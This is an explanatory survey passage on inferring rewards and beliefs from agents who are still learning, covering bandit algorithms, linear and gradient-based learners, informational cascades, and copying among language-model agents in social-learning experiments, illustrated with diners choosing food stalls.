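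A demonstrator who learns efficiently makes few visits to bad stalls, so the observer has trouble valuing them. A standard upper-confidence-bound learner visits a worse stall a number of times proportional to $\log T$. If he ate 100 million lunches instead of 10,000, $\log T$ would double, and the lower bound on the observer's error would fall by only 29%. In Guo and colleagues' analysis, the error falls faster when the learner uses larger confidence widths, which make him explore more and lose more reward. With two arms, the observer's error is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{\Delta / \mathrm{Reg}(T)}$, so to halve it she needs a demonstrator with four times the regret.

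Their simulations matched this. With two arms worth 1 and 0.5, the observer's squared error was almost exactly inversely proportional to the demonstrator's regret. With four arms, the observer made larger errors about the worst arms, because the demonstrator abandoned them soonest.

Guo and colleagues also tried the method on battery data, where each arm is a charging protocol and its reward is how long the battery lasts. An engineer searching for the best protocol leaves a record of which ones she tested, and an observer might want to estimate the value of each without repeating the experiments. The researchers fitted lifetime distributions to a mix of real measurements and physical simulations, then ran an upper-confidence-bound learner on 20 protocols. The observer's estimates improved as the search got longer. One protocol had similar lifetimes at two temperatures, but the observer estimated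 it more accurately at the lower one, where the protocols' lifetimes were closer together and the learner took longer to reject it.

Another test used a study of fruit-fly genes that influence how the flu virus replicates. Each arm was a gene that the experimenters had switched off. Guo and colleagues drew sets of 100, 200 and 400 arms from almost 13,000, always including one particular gene. The size of the set made little difference to the error for that gene. The rewards in both tests came from real applications, but the learner was a program whose rule the observer knew, so the tests don't show that the method would work on a human experimenter.

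### When options share features

So far, a resident has learned nothing about B from eating at A. In many real choices, though, the options share features. In a *linear bandit*, each option is a list of $d$ numbers, such as price, spiciness and portion size, and its average reward is a weighted sum of them, $R(a) = \langle a, \theta \rangle$, with weights $\theta$. A resident who finds that he dislikes spicy food at C can lower his estimate of every other spicy stall without trying it. The arm-by-arm reasoning above then no longer holds, since he may drop a stall because of meals he ate elsewhere.

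Guha, James and colleagues (2024), in *One Shot Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Linear Bandits*, found a different way to recover the weights $\theta$ from one demonstrator. They assume that the demonstrator uses *phased elimination*, a version of successive elimination for linear bandits. He works in phases of growing length, and at the end of phase $\ell$ he estimates the weights from that phase's rewards. He then drops every option that seems to fall short of the best by more than $2 \times 2^{-\ell}$, a threshold that halves with each phase.

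The observer uses only the options that the resident dropped in the last phase. He kept them through every earlier phase, so their rewards must be just below the best one. She assigns them all the same value, slightly less than the best reward, and finds the weights that fit those values by least squares. For example, if a cheap small meal, an expensive large one and a moderately priced spicy one are all nearly as good as the best, she can tell how he trades off price, size and spiciness. She needs $d$ such options, and they have to differ from one another in enough directions.

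How quickly the estimate improves depends on the shape of the set of options near the best one, which Guha and colleagues describe with a smoothness constant $\omega > 1$. The error of their estimate shrinks in proportion to $T^{-(\omega-1)/(2\omega)}$, which is $T^{-1/4}$ for $\omega = 2$. As $\omega$ grows, the rate approaches $T^{-1/2}$, which matches the dependence on $T$ in their lower bound of about $\sqrt{d/T}$.

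In simulations with 4,000 options, the error fell at close to the $T^{-1/2}$ rate. With eight features and options spread over an ordinary sphere, the observer's weights had a relative error of 0.28, while the demonstrator's own final estimate had an error of 1.14. An observer can therefore end up with better weights than the agent she watched. However, Guha and colleagues told the observer which option was best, what it was worth and which options remained in each phase, all of which the demonstrator had to learn.

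Another test used the MovieLens film ratings. Each user's tastes were derived from real ratings, and a simulated learner chose films for that user. The relative error was 0.29 with two features and 0.50 with eight. An error of 0.50 is half the length of the weight vector, which would be too large for many purposes.

### When the observer does not know the rule

All these estimators require the observer to know how the demonstrator learns, not just that he learns well. Suppose a resident with 1,000 lunches ahead of him picks stalls at random for the first 100, then commits to the one with the best average. Guo and colleagues use this *explore-then-commit* learner as a counterexample. The learner's regret per lunch falls towards zero if he explores for about $T^{2/3}$ of his $T$ lunches, so he counts as a no-regret learner. But only his final choice of stall depends on how the meals taste.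 The newcomer sees about 33 visits to each stall followed by 900 to A, and she would see much the same if B were worth 0.2. She learns almost nothing about the size of the gaps from one such resident. A crowd of them would reveal more, because more would commit to B by mistake if it were nearly as good as A.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove their more general impossibility result with an even simpler learner, who goes to A every day from the start. He has no regret if the true rewards are $(1, 0, 0)$ or if they are $(\frac13, \frac13, \frac13)$. These two reward functions are about 0.82 apart in Euclidean distance, so whatever the observer guesses on a given day, her errors under the two possibilities add up to at least 0.82. Over $T$ days, her total error is therefore at least $0.41\,T$ under one of them, and watching longer doesn't lower this average.

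A resident can hide the gaps even if he explores. This learner was lucky on his first day and never had to explore, whereas a resident who did well whatever the rewards were would have to try the other stalls. The explore-then-commit learner does try them, and his choices still hide the gaps. This does not contradict the positive results of Guo and colleagues, because "no-regret" describes how much reward a learner loses in the long run, while "successive elimination" describes what he does after each meal. If the newcomer knows that a resident eliminates stalls by the rule above, she can infer from his 115th and last visit to C that the gap is about 0.8. If she knows only that he has no regret, the same visit is consistent with almost any gap.

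Abdel Sadek and colleagues obtain a positive result for a learner who chooses by the Boltzmann formula from his current estimates of the rewards. These estimates $\hat{R}_t$ may start out wrong, but they have to approach the truth fast enough that their total error over $T$ days grows more slowly than $T$. The observer can then ignore the order of the visits. She takes the share $p_t(a)$ of visits that each stall has received so far, averages the logarithms of these shares to get $L_t$, and calculates

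$$R_t(a) = \frac{\log p_t(a) - L_t}{\beta} + \frac{\sigma}{K},$$

where $K$ is the number of stalls and $\sigma$ is the sum of their rewards, which fixes the overall level. For the three stalls, $\beta = 2$ and $\sigma = 1.9$. In the long run the logarithms of the shares are −0.56, −1.16 and −2.16, with an average of −1.29. Subtracting that average, halving the results and adding 0.63 gives 1.0, 0.7 and 0.2, the true rewards.

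The method works because the early, mistaken visits become a smaller and smaller part of the total. Its error comes from chance variation in the visit shares and from the resident's own early mistakes. If his total error grows like $\sqrt{T}$, the observer's grows only slightly faster, so her average error per day tends towards zero. The bound divides both errors by the smallest visit share, so rarely visited stalls raise it the most. C gets about 12% of visits, which multiplies both errors by almost nine.

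This learner is easy to interpret because he never stops making bad choices. Even after he knows the rewards perfectly, he keeps going to B and C, so here too the exploration that a newcomer needs lowers the resident's reward, by about 0.19 a lunch. Because this loss continues for ever, he is not a no-regret learner. He could become one if $\beta$ grew over time, but his visits to C would then become too rare for the formula to work well.

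Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave several questions about the Boltzmann learner open. They conjecture that some method can predict his eventual choice probabilities with a total error of order $\beta\sqrt{KT}$. The error here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They conjecture a similar bound when the state changes. They have proved that any method that predicts his choices this well would also find his best action with little total loss. In their model, the learner sees the exact average reward after each choice, and they don't know whether the results carry over to meals that vary from day to day.

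### Recovering beliefs instead of rewards

An explorer acts on what he believes about the stalls, and the newcomer may want to know those beliefs for their own sake. Petriconi and colleagues try to recover the gaps that a learner believes in at each moment. Their starting point is *Thompson sampling*, in which a learner holds a bell-curve belief about each arm, draws one random value from each curve and picks the arm with the highest draw. He therefore chooses each arm with exactly the probability that he thinks it is the best. No simple formula connects these probabilities to his beliefs, so Petriconi and colleagues use a close approximation that has one:

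$$q_a = v\left(\frac{\mu_a - \kappa}{\sigma_a}\right).$$

Here $q_a$ is the probability that the agent chooses arm $a$, $\mu_a$ is the value the agent expects from it, and $\sigma_a$ is the agent's uncertainty about that value. The function $v$ rises from 0 to 1, like the cumulative normal distribution, and $\kappa$ makes the probabilities add up to 1.

The observer can work out $\sigma_a$ because it depends on how often he has visited each stall and not on how the meals turned out. She does need to know how uncertain he was at the start and how much meals vary. She then inverts $v$ and subtracts, which removes the unknown $\kappa$:

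$$\mu_{a^*} - \mu_a = \sigma_{a^*}\, v^{-1}(q_{a^*}) - \sigma_a\, v^{-1}(q_a).$$

Because she can't see which arm is truly best, she uses the most visited one as $a^*$.

Take a resident who has eaten at A 24 times, at B 15 times and at C three times. If his initial beliefs and the meals both have a variance of 1, his uncertainties are 0.2, 0.25 and 0.5. Suppose he chooses A today with probability 60%, B with 30% and C with 10%. If $v$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the formula implies that he believes B is 0.18 worse than A and C is 0.69 worse. The true gaps are 0.3 and 0.8, so he overrates both relative to A. The newcomer has learned this resident's opinion but doesn't know that it is wrong.

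The calculation becomes unstable as he settles on one choice. Mistaking a 30% chance of visiting B for 30.9% changes B's term in the formula by less than 0.01, but mistaking a 0.1% chance for 1%, an error of the same size, changes it by 0.19. Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only rounds in which the learner picks an arm other than his usual one and both arms had at least some minimum probability $\gamma$.

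The observer also has to estimate the learner's choice probabilities, and seeing him eat lunch somewhere once doesn't reveal how likely he was to eat there. Petriconi and colleagues suggest watching a learner who updates his beliefs only after a batch of choices, so that the observer can count how often he picks each arm within the batch. For four arms and 20,000 rounds, their formula guarantees with 95% confidence that every estimate is within 9.4 percentage points of the true probability if batches contain 500 choices, and within 4.3 if they contain 2,000. But a learner with larger batches updates less often, so his beliefs stay out of date for longer.

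They tested the method on four arms with average rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. In the batched runs, raising $\gamma$ made the calculation more stable but left fewer usable rounds. In another experiment, the observer knew the exact choice probabilities of several learners, including a true Thompson sampler, and applied a formula that fitted none of them perfectly. Her average error in the usable rounds levelled off.

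The error averaged over all rounds kept falling, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because by then the learners mostly chose their usual arm, whose gap from itself is zero by definition. The experiment set $\gamma$ at 0.4, so it counted only rounds in which two arms shared at least 80% of the probability. Petriconi and colleagues also kept only runs in which the learner stayed close enough to the assumed rule. The results are therefore most informative about close contests between two favourites, and give little information about how bad the learner thought the worst arm was.

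The distinction between inferring beliefs and inferring true rewards is smaller in the work of Guo and colleagues than it first appears. Their observer directly recovers the difference between the demonstrator's two averages on the day he gives up, which is also a fact about his beliefs. That difference is close to the true gap only because he has eaten enough meals by then. If he had dropped B after two bad lunches, the observer could have inferred his opinion of the food but not its quality.

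### Watching somebody learn a longer task

Earlier research considered learners in full MDPs, where an action changes what the agent can do next. In *Learning from a Learner*, Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019) give the example of Bob, who speaks no Japanese and watches his friend Alice learn a board game from her grandfather. Bob can't ask about the rules, but he sees Alice get better. They ask whether he can work out what she is trying to achieve and then play better than she does.

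Jacq and colleagues assume that the learner improves in a particular way. She works out how good each action is if she carries on with her old policy $\pi_1$ afterwards, counting a bonus for keeping her choices varied. Her new policy $\pi_2$ then chooses actions by the Boltzmann formula applied to those values. The logarithm of the new policy therefore reveals the values under the old one, and the observer can remove the part that comes from later states:

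$$\bar{r}(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\Big(\log \pi_2(a \mid s) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1(\cdot \mid s') \,\|\, \pi_2(\cdot \mid s'))\big]\Big).$$

The last term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new policies in the next state, averaged over the states the action may lead to. The formula recovers the true reward up to potential shaping, so the recovered reward has the same best policy. With only one state, as on the square, the last term is the same for every stall, so the formula reduces to the logarithm of the visit probabilities.

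An observer can recover a learner's reward from a single improvement if it knows the policies before and after exactly. In a small grid world, a learner scored −19.7 by moving at random and 0.72 after one improvement. An observer who recovered the reward from these two policies and then optimised it scored 5.68, the best possible result.

In a harder test, the observer saw only 1,000 moves from each policy and assumed a $\beta$ of about 1.4 when the true value was 3.3. Jacq and colleagues also included learners that did not improve in the way the observer assumed. When each of the learner's policies was a random mixture of the best policy and one that picks every action equally often, the learner scored 1.76 and the observer 3.95. With Q-learning, a common algorithm that updates its value estimates after each step, the learner scored 3.99 and the observer 3.65, a difference well within the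 variation between runs. The method tolerated some errors about the learning rule, although the observer did not always outscore the learner.

Real learners also get worse at times. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner*, Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli (2020) therefore drop the assumption of steady improvement. They assume instead that each update moves the parameters of the learner's policy in the direction that would increase expected reward fastest, though a step in that direction can overshoot and make performance worse. If the reward is a weighted sum of known features, the observer can predict how each set of weights would have moved the parameters and choose the weights whose predictions best match the movements she saw. This is a least-squares problem with an exact solution.

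Suppose a resident of the square has one parameter per stall and applies the Boltzmann formula to them with $\beta = 1$. His parameters start equal, so he visits each stall a third of the time and gets 0.633 per lunch on average. The gradient for each stall is its visit probability times the amount by which it exceeds that average, which gives 0.122 for A, 0.022 for B and −0.144 for C. An observer who sees the parameters move by these amounts can multiply the differences between them by three to recover the gaps of 0.3 and 0.8. If she doesn't know his step size, she again learns only their ratio.

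In practice the observer sees the learner's actions but not his policy parameters, so Ramponi and colleagues first fit a policy to the behaviour from each stage of learning. They then alternate between estimating the step sizes and the reward weights until both settle. Their error bound has one part that shrinks as the observer sees more updates and another that shrinks only if she sees more behaviour from each policy. In their simulations, however, the second part did not noticeably affect the weights they recovered.

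### Which rule, which period and whose beliefs

Before the newcomer can use any of these methods, she must decide how the residents learn. She can rule out some possibilities from her notebook. A resident who learns by eliminating stalls will stop going to C well before B, and will visit the remaining stalls equally often. One who explores and then commits will drop both on the same day. An upper-confidence-bound learner returns to B at longer and longer intervals, and a Boltzmann learner with a fixed $\beta$ never stops going to C. She can't settle everything this way, because narrower confidence widths with smaller gaps would produce the same visits as wider ones with larger gaps. People may also follow none of these rules. Guo and colleagues note that humans tend to randomise, and they leave randomised learners as an open problem.

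An observer's intuition about how others learn may also mislead her. In *Can You See How I Learn?* (2025), Hilpert, Hou and colleagues showed nine people videos of a program learning to cross a frozen lake without falling through holes. The viewers readily described what they thought it wanted and knew. One inferred that it was trying to reach the exit "as safely as possible", although its reward function contained nothing about safety. An observer who mistakes a by-product of learning for a goal will include it in the reward function she infers.

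The observer also has to decide which part of the record to use. Kong, Zhang and Shen (2026), in *Inverse Contextual Bandits without Rewards*, recommend discarding the early exploration, which is the part that Guo and colleagues need. Their learner faces different options each day, and their observer wants to predict the best one. She discards an initial stretch and fits a linear scoring rule to the later choices, assuming that by then the learner picks the best option more than half the time. She has to discard enough to avoid imitating the learner's early mistakes, while keeping enough choices to fit the rule.

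In simulations with 200 options and 50 features, the error was lowest for an intermediate cut. An observer who kept everything estimated the weights less accurately than the learner did. With the best cut, which Kong and colleagues picked in hindsight, she did about as well as he did, without seeing any rewards. They also tried discarding the first $N^{0.9}$ of $N$ rounds, or about 4,000 out of 10,000, a rule she could apply in advance. It gave erratic results for short records but came close to the best cut for long ones.

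The two recommendations suit different situations. When the options change daily, even an experienced learner must keep comparing them, and his choices continue to reveal how he weighs their features. The square, however, has the same three stalls every day. If the newcomer discarded the early visits of a resident who eliminates stalls, she would be left with a long list of lunches at A. She could learn from that list where to eat, but not how large the gaps in value between the stalls are.

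Finally, she has to decide whether she wants to learn a resident's opinion of the food or its true value. She can infer the true value from his opinion only if he has tried each stall often enough, and the way people explore makes that less likely. Guo and colleagues point out that averages are biased when a learner uses earlier results to decide what to sample next. A resident who happens to have several bad meals at B stops going there and never has the good ones that would correct his opinion, while one who starts with several good meals keeps going back and finds out what B is really like. Opinions of abandoned stalls therefore tend to be too low, and a newcomer who infers those opinions perfectly will still underestimate the stalls if she treats them as true values.

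## What a larger crowd adds and what copying takes away

If a resident's visits to B grow in proportion to $\log T$, the newcomer would have to watch him for $10^{400}$ lunches to see a hundred times as many visits as she would see in 10,000. She could see that many by watching a hundred residents for 10,000 lunches each, provided that they learn independently.

### Adding up independent histories

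Residents are independent if each decides from his own meals alone, and one man's luck with the food has no bearing on another's. The newcomer can then add up the logarithms of their likelihoods:

$$\log P(\mathcal{D} \mid R) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \log P(h_m \mid R).$$

Suppose each history favours the true reward over some rival by an average of only 0.1 on this scale, a factor of about 1.1. A hundred histories then favour it by about 10, a factor of 22,000.

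The same addition extends the limit that Guo and colleagues proved for a single demonstrator. Their theorem rests on how differently a resident behaves in two nearly identical towns. Measured as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, these differences add up over independent residents, so $M$ residents who eat at B an average of $\bar{n}$ times each count as one resident with $M\bar{n}$ visits:

$$\frac{1}{16\sqrt{\bar{n}}} \quad\text{becomes}\quad \frac{1}{16\sqrt{M\bar{n}}}.$$

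With 25 visits, the bound is 0.0125 for one resident and 0.00125 for a hundred. Guo and colleagues state the bound only for one demonstrator, and extending it to a crowd fails if the residents influence each other at all.

No observer can beat this bound, but the newcomer may do much worse. Even if she saw all 2,500 meals, each good or bad with equal chance, her average would typically be off by about 0.008. Pooling reduces only the errors that differ from resident to resident, so a mistake that everybody makes in the same way stays in the average. The ambiguities of level and scale also remain, because no history resolves them.

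### Gaps that only a crowd reveals

You can't tell from one explore-then-commit resident how much the stalls differ in value, but you can from a crowd of them. Suppose each resident eats eight times at A and eight times at B, then always eats at the stall with the better average. Individual meals vary around each stall's true value with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 1.

The difference between his two averages has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1/8 + 1/8} = 0.5$. The true gap is 0.3, so bad luck often leads him to the wrong stall. He settles on A with probability

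$$p = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta_B}{\sigma\sqrt{2/n}}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{0.3}{0.5}\right) = \Phi(0.6) \approx 0.73,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $n = 8$ is the number of trial meals at each stall. The newcomer counts the share $\hat{p}$ of residents who settled on A and works backwards:

$$\hat{\Delta}_B = \sigma\sqrt{2/n}\;\Phi^{-1}(\hat{p}).$$

If 726 of 1,000 residents settled on A, she estimates a gap of 0.30, with a standard error of about 0.02. With 100 residents, the standard error is about 0.07. If she had tasted all the trial meals of the 1,000 residents herself, the standard error would be 0.016. Their final choices alone are therefore as informative as tasting the trial meals of about 560 residents.

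She learns how large the gap is from the people who chose wrongly, so careful residents are again less useful to her. If each resident ate 200 trial meals at each stall, only about one in 740 would settle on B. In a crowd of 100, there would be an 87% chance that nobody chose B. If nobody did, she could conclude only that the gap was not very small.

To use the formula, she must know $n$ and $\sigma$. She can count the trial meals in her notebook, but she can't see how much the meals vary. If the standard deviation were really 2, about 62% would settle on A, and if she assumed it was 1, she would estimate a gap of 0.15. With more than two stalls, she could still recover the ratios of the gaps if meals vary equally at all of them.

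The choice model matters as much here as it did for one resident. An observer who mistook these final choices for Boltzmann choices with $\beta = 2$ would infer a gap of 0.49. The formula also assumes that everyone has the same tastes. If 73% of the town preferred A's food and 27% preferred B's, the notebook could look the same.

### Many learners who adjust gradually

The residents so far have picked from a short list, but people also adjust things by degrees. For example, each resident might cook his own soup and keep changing the amounts of salt and chilli. A recipe is a pair of numbers $\theta$, and $R(\theta)$ is how good the soup is on average. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025) shows how an observer can reconstruct the whole function $R$ from many such learners, including its values for recipes that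 nobody settles on.

The agents learn one after another by *stochastic gradient ascent*. Each agent tastes his soup, forms a noisy estimate of the direction in which the recipe would improve fastest, and takes a small step that way:

$$\theta_{k+1} = \theta_k + \varepsilon\, \nabla r_k(\theta_k).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is his step size and $\nabla r_k$ is the noisy gradient. After a limited number of steps, the next agent takes over, starting from a new recipe drawn from a distribution $\pi$ that the observer knows. She sees the recipes but not how the soup tastes, so each change in a recipe gives her a noisy gradient. Krishnamurthy calls the method *passive* because she doesn't choose the points where these gradients are evaluated.

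She keeps a recipe of her own, $\alpha$, and moves it each time an agent changes his. In terms of what she sees, the simplest version of the update is

$$\alpha_{k+1} = \alpha_k + \frac{K_\Delta(\theta_k - \alpha_k)}{2\pi(\alpha_k)}\,(\theta_{k+1} - \theta_k) + \sqrt{\mu}\;\xi_k.$$

The *kernel* $K_\Delta$ is a bell curve of width $\Delta$. It gives a change a large weight if the agent's recipe was close to hers and almost none if it was far away. Dividing by $\pi$ corrects for more agents starting in some regions than in others. The last term is random noise $\xi_k$, which she adds herself and scales through $\mu$. A gradient climb with added noise is called *Langevin dynamics*. Without the noise, $\alpha$ would climb to the nearest peak and stay there.

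The noise keeps $\alpha$ wandering, and $\alpha$ spends more time where the reward is higher. For small steps and a narrow kernel, the long-run density of $\alpha$ is proportional to $\exp(\beta R(\alpha))$, with $\beta = \varepsilon/\mu$. She takes the logarithm of a histogram of the values $\alpha$ has visited, which gives her $\beta R$ plus a constant. This density resembles the Boltzmann choice rule, but it describes her sampling procedure and doesn't assume that the agents follow that rule. As with the stalls, she can't recover the level of the reward, and she can recover its scale only if she knows the agents' step size.

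Krishnamurthy simulated 100,000 agents who took 100 steps each on a reward function with two parameters and two peaks. The observer used a variant of the update that leads to the same density. The observer's kernel gave an agent 0.1 away 61% of the maximum weight, and one 0.5 away about four millionths of it. Krishnamurthy compared the observer's histogram with that of a standard Langevin sampler, which can evaluate the gradient at any point. The two histograms differed by 0.012 for one parameter and 0.020 for the other, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The observer therefore lost little by not choosing where the agents experimented.

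The observer loses much more when there are many parameters. Krishnamurthy's largest example has 124, and with so many, an agent hardly ever comes close to the observer's own recipe, so $\alpha$ rarely moves. Running several observers in parallel helped very little unless their number grew exponentially with the number of parameters. Krishnamurthy instead has the observer average gradients from a large pool of points before each step, giving more weight to those from nearer points. This version also works when the observer doesn't know $\pi$.

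The other cost is time. Snow and Krishnamurthy (2023), in *Finite-Sample Bounds for Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Passive Langevin Dynamics*, bounded the distance between the observer's distribution and the ideal one after $k$ steps of size $\mu$. The bound is of order

$$k\mu\sqrt{\mu} + e^{-k\mu}.$$

The exponential term shrinks as the starting point loses its influence, while the other term grows as small errors accumulate from step to step. To make both small, she needs smaller steps and many more of them. Ignoring constants, reducing each term from 0.1 to 0.01 takes about 800 times as many steps.

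The kernel slows the method down because it must be narrow to exclude gradients from points far from $\alpha$, and a narrow kernel discards nearly all the data. *Malliavin Calculus for Counterfactual Gradient Estimation in Adaptive Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy and Snow, 2026) removes the kernel. It estimates the gradient the agents would have had if their paths had passed exactly through $\alpha$, an event with probability zero. Malliavin calculus, which measures how a random path responds to the noise that drives it, allows this gradient to be written as a ratio of two averages over all the paths. The error then falls with the square root of the number of paths, as it does for an ordinary average. However, the observer needs the second derivative of the reward along each path as well as the gradient.

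In all these versions, the observer must know each agent's exact recipe after every change, which is more than the newcomer can see from her bench. The versions also depend on each new cook starting from a fresh random recipe. If every new cook started with his neighbour's finished soup instead, the crowd would never try most recipes, and an observer who assumed random starts would be using the wrong $\pi$.

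### When residents follow one another

Newcomers to a town look at where others eat, and so do residents. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, showed that people who choose in turn may rationally do what others are doing instead of using their own information, and that the result is inefficient. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change in Informational Cascades*, called this an *informational cascade*, which occurs when someone who has seen the earlier choices does best to follow them, whatever their own information suggests.

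A small model shows how quickly a cascade can start. Either stall A or stall B is better, with equal probability. Each resident gets a private hint, such as the smell from the kitchen, that points to the better stall 70% of the time. The residents choose one after another. Each sees the earlier choices but not the earlier hints, and tosses a coin if the evidence is balanced.

Suppose A is better:

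1. The first resident follows his hint and goes to A with probability 0.7.
2. If he did, the second resident also goes to A if his own hint favours it. If his hint favours B, the evidence is balanced and he tosses a coin. He therefore joins the first with probability $0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.85$.
3. If both went to A, the third goes there too, even if his hint favours B. The first man's choice cancels that hint, and the second man's choice still leans towards A.
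4. The fourth knows that the third would have gone to A regardless, so he has learnt nothing from him. He is in the same position and does the same, as does everybody after him.

Both of the first two residents choose A with probability $0.7 \times 0.85 = 0.595$, and both choose B with probability $0.3 \times 0.65 = 0.195$. Otherwise they split, their choices cancel, and the next two start afresh. The town therefore ends up at the wrong stall with probability

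$$\frac{0.195}{0.595 + 0.195} \approx 0.25.$$

A cascade has begun by the sixth resident in 99% of towns. Each later resident who joins it is right 75% of the time, compared with 70% if he decided alone, but his choice gives the next person no new information.

The newcomer who watches 1,000 residents join the queue at stall B, one after another, should be only about 75% sure that B is better. The first two choices give odds of about three to one, and the other 998 leave the odds unchanged. The whole queue provides as much evidence as about 1.3 independent choices. If the 1,000 residents had each followed their own hints, about 700 would have gone to the better stall, and the chance that the majority was wrong would be far below one in a trillion. An observer who mistakes the queue for independent choices would be practically certain that B is better, but she would be wrong in about a quarter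 of such towns.

Bikhchandani and colleagues use cascades to explain why behaviour is often uniform within one place, and why mass behaviour is fragile. In the model, two towns with the same food and the same tastes settle on different stalls 37% of the time. A newcomer who compared them might conclude that they valued different things. Cascades are fragile because they rest on weak evidence. If a critic who is right 80% of the time recommends the other stall, this outweighs everything the earlier choices revealed, and the next resident goes back to following his own hint. The same recommendation would not overturn a habit based on 1,000 independent judgements.

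### Shared reviews do not solve the problem

These errors can persist even when people can see how much others enjoyed their meals. Suppose a board on the square lists every past visit with its rating, good or bad. A's meals are good 70% of the time and B's 50%. There is a $0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.15$ probability that the first meal at A is bad and the first at B is good. If each visitor eats once, at the stall with the better average so far, everybody then goes to B. A's average stays at zero because nobody else eats there, and B's stays above zero because its first meal was good.

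Visitors who stay for a few days have some reason to experiment, because they can use what they learn before they leave. Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, proved that this incentive does not guarantee that the group settles on the better option. In their model, each agent makes a fixed number of consecutive choices, sees all earlier choices and rewards, and plans as well as possible for his own stay. Each choice of a real option also carries a small penalty, so nobody experiments without something to gain. However long the stay, there is some chance that the agents give up on the better option after a limited number of tries, so the expected total loss grows in proportion to the number of agents. The result holds whether agents care about the sum of their rewards, the best one or the worst one.

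Experimenting benefits later visitors too, but each visitor considers only his own benefit. Banihashem and colleagues note that people who stay indefinitely avoid this failure, essentially because each could eventually find the best option alone. The newcomer on the square should therefore be more wary of a busy stall full of tourists than of one full of longtime residents.

*From Solo to Social Learning* (Jha, Kleiman-Weiner and Jaques, 2026) reports a similar narrowing among language models. Ten copies of a model played a 25-armed bandit for 100 rounds. In each round, an agent could look at a peer's last choice and its payoff before choosing an arm. Thinking about whom to watch and choosing an arm drew on the same budget of tokens, the units of text a model processes.

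All three models tested earned less reward per token when they could watch their peers, by 30%, 42% and 52%. Only the 52% drop, for GPT-OSS-20B, was statistically significant. That model's total reward also fell by 21%, while the other two models' totals hardly changed. In 93% of comparable cases, an option that a GPT-OSS agent copied was better than the best it had found alone. But the agents soon concentrated on these options, and the group tried far fewer different options than agents working alone.

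Watching peers could provide useful information. A simple upper-confidence-bound rule extended to choose which peer to watch earned about 0.26 more per round than the same rule without peers. Jha and colleagues then prevented the agents from watching anyone on a random 15% of turns and made them try something new instead. The GPT-OSS agents explored more but still did not reliably outperform agents working alone under the same restriction, so too little exploration was only part of the problem. Some agents using another model, Qwen3-14B, deliberated for so long that they ran out of tokens before choosing. They completed 81% of their turns, compared with 98% when they worked alone.

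### How many independent choices are there?

The newcomer can still learn from a crowd that copies if she stops counting heads. If the choices of any two residents have the same correlation $\rho$, then for estimating an average $M$ of them are worth

$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{M}{1 + (M-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. This is the *effective sample size*. With 1,000 residents and a correlation of only 0.05, it is about 20, and no crowd with that correlation can be worth more than 20 however large it grows. In the example of residents who try A and B eight times each, the standard error of the estimated gap would rise from 0.02 to 0.15.

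An observer does better if she knows which choices were independent. In the cascade model, the majority of 21 residents who choose without seeing anyone else is right 97% of the time, while a queue of 1,000 gives the right answer 75% of the time. She might look for people who ate on the square before it became busy, or who come when nobody else is there. Early choosers in a queue are useful for the same reason, but there are very few of them before a cascade starts.

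Timing can also reveal who copied whom. If a man moves to B the day after his neighbour did, and has followed his neighbour this way several times before, she should count the two moves as little more than one move. His later visits are more informative than his first, because by then he has eaten there. A resident who leaves a popular stall is particularly informative, since his experience had to outweigh the example of everybody who stayed.

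The most complete remedy is to put copying into the choice model. Let $N(m)$ be the people whose choices resident $m$ saw before he made his own. For one choice each, the likelihood becomes

$$P(\mathcal{D} \mid R) = \prod_{m=1}^{M} P\big(a_m \mid R, \{a_j : j \in N(m)\}\big).$$

Once a cascade has started, the next resident joins it with probability 1 whichever stall is better. The probability of his choice is therefore the same under every reward function she is considering, and it cancels when she applies Bayes' rule. She doesn't have to decide separately how much to discount the followers, as long as she knows who saw whom and how each resident interpreted what he saw.

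Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) found in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* that people are selective about whom they watch and for how long. They recruited 222 people to play a treasure-hunting game and excluded 16 for very low scores. Each participant had to reach one of three chests, usually after finding which of several wizards held the amulet that opened a barrier. A computer-controlled player knew where the amulets were but might be heading for a different chest. At each step, participants could watch that player move for a small penalty or move themselves for a larger one.

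Ying and colleagues modelled a player who infers another player's goal from his moves, predicts what his next moves would reveal, and watches only while this is worthwhile. Across 54 game layouts, the number of steps the model spent watching correlated at 0.83 with the participants' average. Participants spent 77.4 points per game, compared with 76.7 for the model and 83.7 for a version that assumed the other player always shared its goal. On one map, people watched for 2.9 steps on average, but for 7.0 after the researchers added two more wizards. On another, they stopped after about four steps, once the other player was clearly going somewhere that didn't concern them.

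A newcomer who assumes that every resident copies whoever is nearest would therefore misjudge how independent their choices are. A vegetarian has little reason to copy a neighbour who always orders lamb. If people in the square behave like players in the game, he will mostly watch people whose aims seem relevant to his own and who seem to know more than he does.

With artificial agents, an observer may have a record of who copied whom. In a further experiment, Jha and colleagues let groups of five language-model agents write instructions for themselves, revise them, and copy them from one another. The researchers traced each agent's final instructions back to the first revision they came from. When GPT-OSS-120B agents worked alone, the five sets of instructions came from an average of 4.8 separate first revisions. When the agents could watch each other, all five sets came from one, so an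 observer who treated their similar instructions as independent evidence would be counting one discovery five times. For a second model, GLM-5.3-Flash, the average number of separate first revisions fell from five to 2.3 when the agents could watch each other.

Copying does less harm if people explore alone first. In the cascade model, if the first 21 residents chose without seeing each other and everyone after them saw all those choices, the crowd would choose the right stall about 97% of the time. Jha and colleagues tested the effect of timing by giving each agent four chances to watch a peer. GLM agents who watched once in each quarter of the run finished 2.4 percentage points more accurate than those who used all four chances in the first ten rounds, when their peers had done less worth copying. GPT-OSS agents showed a similar difference, but it was not statistically significant.

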